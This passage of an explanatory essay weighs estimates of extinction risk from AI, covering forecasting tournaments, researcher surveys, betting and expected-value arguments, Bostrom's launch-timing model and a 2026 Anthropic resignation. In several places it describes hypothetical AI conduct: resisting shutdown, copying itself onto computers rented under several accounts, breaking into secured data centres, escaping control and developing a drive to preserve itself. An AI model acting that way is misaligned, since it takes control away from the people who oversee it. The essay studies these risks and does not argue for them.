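The participants might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. They searched for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find by 2030 that AI systems could act on their own in certain ways, including resisting being shut down outside a controlled environment. FRI calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a representative pair of opponents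 from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent.

There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes, questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement, were hard to find. Suppose a worried person and a sceptic both give a 50 percent chance that a certain test will go badly. The worried person would put the risk at 30 percent after a bad result and 10 percent after a good one, so her current estimate is 20 percent. The sceptic would put it at 0.2 percent after a bad result and zero after a good one, so his current estimate is 0.1 percent. The gap between them is 19.9 points now, and it would be 29.8 points after a bad result and 10 after a good one, which also averages 19.9. Each would learn something from the test, but on average it would not bring them closer. For that to happen, they would have to disagree about how likely a bad result is. In the 2022 tournament, however,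 the people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-range indicators.

Even the METR question was ambiguous. One reader of the report asked whether resisting a shutdown meant that an AI system could copy itself onto computers it had rented under several accounts, or that it could break into secured computing centres, which would be much harder.

FRI found more support for its third explanation, that the two sides had different expectations about the long run. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to surpass people in everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median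 probability of 30 percent, and the concerned participants 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or make people miserable, defined as average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

Many sceptics doubted that AI would kill everyone within 77 years, but these figures of 30 and 40 percent show that they were not confident it would turn out well. Some also disliked being called sceptics. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die. However, the thousand-year question combines so many outcomes that two people could both answer 35 percent while fearing quite different futures.

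FRI also found signs of the last explanation, a difference in worldview. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as humans did on most continents. They also trusted arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction. These disagreements are about which reference class to use and what counts as evidence, so one more experiment would not resolve them.

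Participants on both sides did say it would be highly informative if their own peers changed their minds. FRI thinks this is mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. But if each side is waiting for its own most trusted members to change their minds first, neither side's views will change very fast.

### Unfamiliar arguments or different starting points

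Many people who worry about AI suspect that unworried experts have never heard the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people, two-thirds of them academic researchers and about 9 percent AI safety researchers. Roughly one in ten of the people he emailed replied.

Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control. They tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that could escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the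 clusters were not complete opposites.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and acquire power. Only 21 percent knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63 percent had at most heard of it. (In his abstract, Field gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all, which understates their knowledge.) The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

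Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which implies that a good explanation would make sceptics more worried. But the same figures would appear if people who were already worried had then learned terms such as "instrumental convergence". Safety researchers know these terms because of their job, and most people take that job because they are worried. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these two explanations. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, which means that differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

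Field ran a small experiment in which respondents read either one of three short warnings about technology or a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. The warnings had no clearly measurable effect on opinions. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, but FRI's collaboration was a much stronger one. Its median sceptic spent 80 hours on the arguments and ended with a risk estimate of 0.12 percent. Ignorance may explain why some experts have never thought about the risk, but it doesn't explain those sceptics' low estimates.

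In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where the reasoning of optimists and pessimists about existential risk diverges. They studied eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many leading AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used several language models to break each guest's opinion into its premises. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, making more than 9,000 pairs, and had the models mark where the two chains of reasoning contradicted each other.

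About 40 percent of the basic contradictions concerned cause and effect, 26 percent forecasts, some 19 percent present facts, and 11 percent values. The share for present facts was about half what one would expect from the share of factual claims in the interviews. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who represent p(doom) estimates of effectively zero and 99 percent in Field's paper, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how AI will develop and whether it can be controlled. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems would keep a bad one under control. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps rewriting itself, and that there would be no second chance after one such failure.

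People often leave their values unspoken, so a study of what they say on a podcast could miss a moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this by having language models fill in unstated premises, which the models can easily get wrong. Stronger support for their finding comes from FRI's months of direct debate, which also turned up differences about causes and forecasts rather than morals. They conclude that such disagreements can narrow as research and events supply evidence. That is true in principle, but the opposing sides in FRI's debate looked hard for evidence that would narrow theirs by 2030 and found very little.

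### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The numbers that newspapers quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. AI Impacts asked them, among other things, how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

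AI Impacts published its latest survey round, which researchers had answered in December 2024, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, and that the median answer to the same general question was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so many say 5 or 10 percent and few say 7. The median can therefore jump from one round number to the next when a modest share of people change their answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, so the median would have been below 10 percent if slightly fewer had done so. About a quarter gave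 25 percent or more, which pulls the mean far above the median.

The question also covers outcomes other than extinction, so the median of 10 percent doesn't give the probability of extinction alone. One reader of FRI's collaboration report estimated that extinction is perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. At that ratio, a 10 percent answer would imply a 2 percent chance of extinction.

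Small changes of wording can matter even more than the definition. In the same AI Impacts survey, researchers expected a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. The effect was more extreme in a survey of the public that FRI discussed in its tournament report. People who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought that experts would be less susceptible, because most already had settled views.

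The estimates also depend on who replies. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question before it began and got a mean of 50.5 percent, three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. People who go to an event about the end of the world are more likely than other people to expect it. AI Impacts' respondents are a much broader group, but nine in ten of the researchers it wrote to did not reply. It also believes that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. Nobody knows whether the missing answers would raise or lower the median.

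Researchers can give a high p(doom) in a survey without thinking about doom very much. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Researchers who gave extinction or disempowerment a one-in-ten chance also disagreed about what to do. When asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent of respondents chose a faster pace and 34 percent chose a slower one.

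Other recent figures are presented to the public alongside extinction estimates but have little to do with extinction. In late 2025, MIT researchers collected anonymous estimates from 272 experts over three rounds, and the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses or severe damage to privacy. IDM adds that FRI's tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. That was the AI experts' median, and IDM doesn't mention the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent.

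In late spring 2026, FRI asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026), the Greek version of a Bloomberg article on whether AI will kill everyone, uses this polling to conclude that it probably won't, but that the odds are worryingly high. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts thought a catastrophe of at least that size was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was five to six times as likely.

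### Paying for a forecast that nobody can collect on

People answer surveys more carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. Forecasting tournaments deal with this by paying for accuracy, but the usual method of payment doesn't work for forecasts about extinction.

One common rule for scoring forecasts sets the penalty at the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives extinction a 20 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, the penalty should be 0.8², or 0.64, but nobody is left to impose it. A forecaster who wants the smallest penalty should therefore say zero, whatever they believe. The logarithmic rule sets an infinite penalty for saying zero if extinction happens, but nobody would be left to impose that either. Even for catastrophes that leave survivors, a prize payable in 2100 will not motivate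 many adults today.

FRI instead uses reciprocal scoring. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave their own forecasts for distant dates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers most accurately got the highest scores. The idea is that skilled, honest forecasters should give answers close to the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth for oneself. FRI can also pay the winners without waiting for the outcomes.

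Rewarding participants for predicting another group's forecast works only if nobody can guess that group's mistakes. If the real risk is 10 percent but superforecasters say 0.4 percent because they distrust long arguments, a participant who knows their habits wins the prize by writing 0.4 percent. Another who studies the question for a month, arrives at 10 percent and expects other skilled people to do the same gets nothing.

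Something like this may have happened in the tournament. People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. If reciprocal scores measure good judgment, this is evidence for the sceptics. But that top fifth of experts was only five people, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have done better simply because they knew each other's views. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which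 would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to mistake for predictions about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made this mistake in a report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly. It had asked panellists what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress came closest to what had happened. The average answer was 23 percent, which FRI at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. FRI corrected the report after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to a note to its *Introducing LEAP*.

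Someone who expects human extinction can bet on it by taking the money up front, since no one could collect afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, paid Yudkowsky $100. If humanity survives until 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation.

Suppose Yudkowsky values future money at a real interest rate of 2 percent, meaning 2 percent above inflation. The $200 he may owe in 13 years is then worth 200 ÷ 1.02¹³, or about $155, in 2017. He pays only if humanity survives, so if p is the probability of doom by 2030, his expected cost is $155 × (1 − p). At a p of about 35 percent, this equals the $100 he received, so the bet is worthwhile for him only if he thinks doom by 2030 is more likely than that.

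However, the bet is also a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5 percent a year. Neither Caplan nor a bank could collect after human extinction, so a person convinced of doom should prefer any bank that lends for less. Someone paying 20 percent on a credit card should accept Caplan's $100 and pay off part of the card, even if they think doom is impossible. The money is also useful to Yudkowsky only if he spends it. If he saved it at 2 percent until 2030, he would have about $129 toward the $200 he would owe if humanity survived, and he could not use the money if it didn't.

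We can infer just as little from Caplan's side of the bet. If he would otherwise have kept the $100 in a savings account until 2030, those savings would also have been worthless after extinction. If humanity survives, he gets $200 from the bet instead of $129 from the account, so as long as he can rely on Yudkowsky to pay, he should take the bet even if he thinks doom quite likely.

Bets are even less informative about the smaller probabilities on which experts and superforecasters disagree. Suppose someone discounts money at 2 percent a year and receives $100 now, to be repaid in 13 years. If they put the chance of doom before repayment at 3 percent, they should be willing to pay back up to about $133.40. If they put it at 0.38 percent, they should be willing to pay back up to about $129.90. A slightly different interest rate would change the repayment by more than this $3.50 difference.

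## How the possibility of extinction changes the argument

People who cannot agree whether the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1 percent or 20 percent might still agree that it deserves attention, because the loss would be so large. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Human extinction would be an immense loss.
2. The probability that AI will cause it is not negligible.
3. People can do something to lower that probability.

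If all three are true, people should act even though extinction is unlikely, provided that acting doesn't cost too much. To work out how much is too much, economists and philosophers use expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose an action lowers the probability of extinction by Δp, extinction would be a loss of size L, and the action costs C. The rule is to act if

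Δp × L > C.

The formula contains the change in the risk but not the risk itself, so a high p(doom) is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify action. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent and nobody can change it, spending money to reduce it is a waste. If the risk is 0.2 percent and an inexpensive measure would halve it, the measure is worth a thousandth of the value of everything extinction would destroy.

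People already reason this way about smaller disasters. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell puts the chance that any given nuclear reactor will fail catastrophically in his lifetime at less than one in a thousand. If he lived near one, he would still want it to have safety engineers.

### A year's delay, counted in lives

As an invented example, suppose governments are considering a one-year delay in the development of more powerful AI. About 8 billion people are alive, so if the delay cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 8 million lives in expectation. But it also delays medical advances. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if those advances would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay results in 6 million additional deaths. The delay is therefore slightly better than no delay, and it would break even if it cut the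 risk by 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion).

A delay that cut the risk by only 0.05 points would save 4 million expected lives and fail the test. But small changes to the assumptions can reverse that result, and large ones make the original numbers almost irrelevant:

| Assumption | Cost of the delay | Loss from extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.075 points |
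| AI would prevent only 1 in 100 deaths | 0.6 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.0075 points |
| AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 60 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.75 points |
| Count years of life: 10 gained for each death prevented, 40 lost for each person killed | 60 million years | 320 billion years | 0.019 points |
| Also count 800 billion people who would otherwise live in the future | 6 million lives | 808 billion lives | 0.00074 points |

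The highest break-even point is about a thousand times the lowest, and each rests on assumptions that reasonable people hold. Nobody can measure a 0.05-point change in extinction risk anyway. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about the delay can use it to find which number they disagree on.

### Where people reject the premises

Hardly anyone denies that the death of 8 billion people would be a terrible loss. The dispute about the first premise concerns people who would never be born. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of existing people count, whereas on an impersonal view everyone who might live in the future counts too, so the loss could be vastly larger. Estimates of the number of possible future people differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

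The argument can hold even if future generations are not counted. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At that value, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth over $3 trillion to the 340 million people who live in the United States. Chappell cites an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that efforts to reduce such risks pass a cost-benefit test even if only people now alive count.

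Including future generations also assumes that their lives would be good. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* considers what happens if people also replace the expected-value rule with a risk-averse one. Many people would prefer a modest sure gain to a coin flip between 100 units of something good and nothing, even if the coin flip is better on average. A risk-averse rule reflects this preference by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. The worst outcome may be a long future full of misery rather than extinction, and someone who gives that possibility enough extra weight could conclude that extinction would be preferable.

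The second premise is the hardest to establish, since people reach their probabilities by judgment and can't check them. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) distinguishes risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI doom. In the usual sense of those words, a gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk if he knows the odds, and uncertainty if he doesn't know how many of the pockets are red and how many are black. The expected-value rule needs a probability, and under uncertainty there may be no probability that everyone ought to accept.

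Chappell responds by spreading his confidence over several ways of estimating the risk, including humanity's record of survival, the opinions of experts and the fate of earlier human species. Suppose someone gives 90 percent of their confidence to a method that puts the risk at 0.01 percent, and 10 percent to a method that puts it at 10 percent. Their overall estimate is about 1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the method they trust less. Chappell leans towards 1 percent for an existential catastrophe of any kind this century and thinks anything from 0.1 to 5 percent is reasonable, though he admits these are "basically made-up numbers".

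Dividing confidence among several methods protects well against overconfidence in any one of them, but it shifts the problem to choosing the weights. The 1 percent in this example depends almost entirely on giving the alarming method 10 percent of the weight rather than 0.1 percent, and the fact that somebody proposed the method doesn't justify that weight.

Objections to the third premise are strongest when the supposed benefits lie far in the future. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on their effects on the distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) examines the worry that these effects are too unpredictable to matter much in today's decisions. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that the odds of a good effect lasting a billion years are negligible, because the uncertainties compound. For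 example, if an achievement has a 99 percent chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving a million years is less than one in 10⁴³.

Preventing extinction is less vulnerable to this objection than most good works, because extinction is permanent. The objection also does not apply to someone whose only aim is to keep the present population alive. But people disagree about whether a given safety measure lowers or raises the risk, which gives that person a different problem with the third premise.

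### Pascal's mugging

The expected-value rule can justify absurd choices when the stakes are large enough. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a pedestrian for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives in return. The pedestrian puts the chance that this is true at one in a trillion. A quadrillion lives multiplied by one in a trillion is 1,000 lives, so under the rule he should hand over the wallet. If he decides that the chance is a million times smaller, the stranger can promise a million times as many lives.

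Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of vast outcomes govern choices in this way. An obvious remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion. One problem with thresholds is that the ignored risks can add up. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, so a cyclist with a slightly higher threshold could ignore the danger on every such trip, even though the risk over 10,000 trips would be about 1 percent.

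Effective altruists, who often rely on expected value, have a less formal safeguard. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* attributes to them a norm of treating a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical as a sign that something has gone wrong.

A 10 percent risk of extinction is not a case of Pascal's mugging. Ten percent of 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. If the risk were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be less than a hundredth of one death, and the danger would matter only if someone multiplied it by an enormous imagined population. People also routinely take precautions against risks far below 10 percent, such as wearing a bicycle helmet, without being considered fanatical.

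Someone may face a large risk but have only a tiny chance of affecting it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of well-targeted spending had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe is extinction, the spending would save an expected 80,000 people now alive, at $12,500 each. That is a very good price, but a donor who contributes $1,000 has only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference. Whether donating counts as fanaticism depends on whether the donor considers the contribution alone or as part of the larger effort, and a voter can think about a single vote in the same two ways.

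Stating a probability of 10 percent also doesn't make it reasonable. Someone who chose that figure because they felt unable to rule out the danger may be in the same position as the pedestrian, unlike someone who arrived at it by examining how AI systems behave.

### Thorstad and Chappell on small probabilities

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who call reducing existential risk humanity's most important task often assume probabilities they should argue for. In one of his earlier arguments, he starts by granting that the risk is high. A summary of his paper *High risk, low reward* describes a simple model in which a future century counts for less if humanity is less likely to survive to see it.

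Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries in total, including this one. At a risk of 20 percent, that is five centuries, so lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds half a year to humanity's expected future. At a risk of 1 percent, it is a hundred centuries, and the same reduction adds ten years, or twenty times as much. Pessimism about the risk therefore weakens the case that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, because if humanity survives one danger, it is likely to be destroyed by a later one before long.

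Pessimists can avoid this result if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk drops to almost nothing and stays there. Chappell suggests that people might spread so widely through space that no disaster could reach them all, or that well-behaved AI might become very good at preventing disasters. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false.

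Chappell (2025) replied in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a high-stakes theory can't be dismissed just because it is probably false. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that humanity has five centuries left and gives a 1 percent chance to its having a million. The expected number is about 10,005 centuries, and 10,000 of them come from the theory she thinks is almost certainly wrong. Chappell concludes that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless some equally large danger on the other side cancels it out.

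In December 2025 Thorstad called this move the nontrivial probability gambit. He argued that anyone can use it, because anyone can invent a possibility with vast stakes. One of his examples is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols endlessly. Nobody should give this a 1 percent chance, and Thorstad would be comfortable with a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

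The time of perils is less silly, but the version that supports the largest estimates makes several strong claims. Risk must be something like 10 to 20 percent this century, fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that level or less, and stay there without exception for a million years or more. Thorstad sees no reason to assume that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1 percent, or even one in a quadrillion, and he wants his opponents to argue for the number. He also points out that they answer other objections the same way, for example by saying that there is some chance that fanaticism is correct, and that each such answer reduces the expected benefit.

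Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He had used the 1 percent figure to illustrate how expected value works for people who already found the time of perils credible, not to persuade anyone else. He denied that only his side has to justify its starting assumptions, since Thorstad's extreme confidence is also an assumption. He also finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. Another participant gave a good reason for this. People want to survive and will work to keep the risk low, but nobody is working towards endless carols.

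The expected length of humanity's future can be infinite even if the risk of extinction falls only slowly. One reader of Chappell's essay objected that anyone who gives a decent chance to a very long future must believe that the risk in distant centuries is absurdly small, but he withdrew the objection after working through the mathematics. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the second century, 1/3 in the third, and 1/N in century N. The chance of surviving through century N is then 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (N−1)/N, which equals 1/N. Humanity has only one chance in a thousand of lasting a thousand centuries, yet the expected length of its future is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

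Chappell is right that a theory that is probably false can still dominate the calculation. But this makes Thorstad's demand more pressing, because the result then depends almost entirely on how small the probability is. People say "1 percent" when they mean "unlikely", but the whole disagreement is over whether the probability is around 1 percent or far lower, such as one in a quadrillion.

Much of this exchange matters less for AI policy than it might seem. The time of perils hypothesis bears on whether reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, curing malaria, but a government that wants to keep its living citizens alive doesn't need an opinion on it. However, Thorstad makes the same complaint about the claim that AI poses a substantial risk of extinction in the near future, where it matters a great deal. Saying that nobody can rule out a 1 percent chance of AI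 killing everyone doesn't give a reason to believe that the chance is 1 percent.

### When delay also costs lives

Precaution is a natural response to a danger that nobody can measure. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. A strict version of this principle would require AI developers to wait until they could show that their systems were safe. That is good advice if waiting is harmless, but if waiting could also be disastrous, an opponent can apply the strict version to the delay as well, which rules out both options.

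Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, now argues that waiting to build superintelligence is also dangerous. About 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases that kill most of them. Some writers compare building it to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

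In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and their life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the risk of it killing everyone is x, launching it increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

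That figure assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses in later versions of the model, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk is 33 percent without discounting. Both figures are still well above most experts' estimates of the risk.

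In practice, developers could also launch later, when the technology is safer. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, 2.5 percent of people die each year until the launch. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 10 percent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by one percentage point, but 2.5 percent of people die before a launch that would probably have gone well. At these rates, by Bostrom's formula, launching immediately is best for any starting risk below about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is a little over nine years.

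The assumed death rate is much too high for short delays. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent a year because that rate, applied at every age, gives people an average of 40 years left. But real death rates rise with age, and 62 million deaths a year among 8 billion people is less than 0.8 percent. With that rate in the same formula, an immediate launch is best only if the starting risk is below about 6 percent. Many AI researchers in recent surveys gave higher estimates, although they were asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

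Bostrom's more elaborate models account for the fact that safety research will probably go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best policy is often to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The best launch date also varies from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart disease has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades for a safer one.

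The argument so far counts only people who already exist. In 2003 Bostrom showed that, if future generations count equally, even a very long delay could be best if it lowers existential risk. In a preface to the online version of the new paper, he explains that he had planned to include that analysis but left it out for length. Including future generations would change the answer in the same way as in the last row of the table above, where counting 800 billion future people lowered the break-even point about a hundredfold.

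Even for those who care about future generations, delay has risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger from AI against other extinction threats that superintelligence might help remove. In such a model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would remove no more risk than another year of exposure to those other threats would add. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

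The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build superintelligence, reads Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom concludes that high risks are often worth accepting, but writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

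I think Bostrom's argument defeats the claim that any risk of extinction, however small, is reason enough to stop. It is much weaker as a reason to hurry, because it depends on superintelligence delivering enormous medical benefits soon after a successful launch. Bostrom notes that new treatments from less advanced AI would have to go through long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. He expects superintelligence to do much better, but nobody has observed this.

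### What high stakes can justify

High stakes can make research worthwhile even when the action it would inform is not. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, saving 80 million expected lives, and a 95 percent chance that it would achieve nothing. On average the delay would save 4 million lives, fewer than the 6 million lost to it in the original example, so a government should reject it. But if researchers could first find out which possibility is true, the government would delay only in the 5 percent case, for a net saving of 74 million lives. The research is therefore worth up to 3.7 million expected lives.

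In Bostrom's models, safety tests have a similar value. Developers who test a system repeatedly can launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which they couldn't do if they had fixed the launch date in advance. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to hold back the launch when the system fails a test.

High stakes can also justify insurance, meaning measures that cost little compared with the loss they might prevent. Chappell thinks 0.001 percent of the world's resources would be imprudently little to devote to existential risks, and 99.9 percent would be fanatical. Almost every serious proposal falls between these figures, since the lower one is roughly $1 billion a year if "resources" means world economic output. The expected-value argument can show that the right amount is above zero, but specifying it much more precisely requires estimates of Δp.

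High stakes are not evidence that the danger is real. If there is a 2 percent chance that a smell of smoke means fire, it makes sense to evacuate a school but may not make sense to respond to the smell in an empty shed, even though the probability of fire is the same. Someone who becomes more confident that AI will kill everyone because that outcome would be so terrible has counted the stakes twice, once in the size of the loss and again in its probability. Optimists make the same mistake if the prospect of living for 1,400 years makes them more confident that superintelligence will be safe.

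## How to weigh warnings and reassurances from people with an interest

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which an AI model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent.

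Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations disaster or calculated fear marketing. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the warning was simply honest, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Because hardly anyone outside the companies could check whether the danger was real, people argued about whether to trust those who described it.

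### What Coxon and Hubinger claimed

Coxon gave no probability of his own in his posts. In his most quoted sentence, he claimed that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and express fear in private. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also quotes him telling CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, because the worst they can do is hack into something. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, which he thought might become very dangerous in about a year, or perhaps two or three.

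In Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), a former Anthropic employee says he believes "100%" that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is acting on his principles, but adds that nobody can be as careful as they would like in a race.

Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", then separately gave the figure of more than 10 percent as his personal view. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* combined the two claims and attributed to the company a belief that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Protos' *Anthropic's AI doomsayer worked at Ripple* reports that he later clarified that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about AI that builds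 successively better AI.

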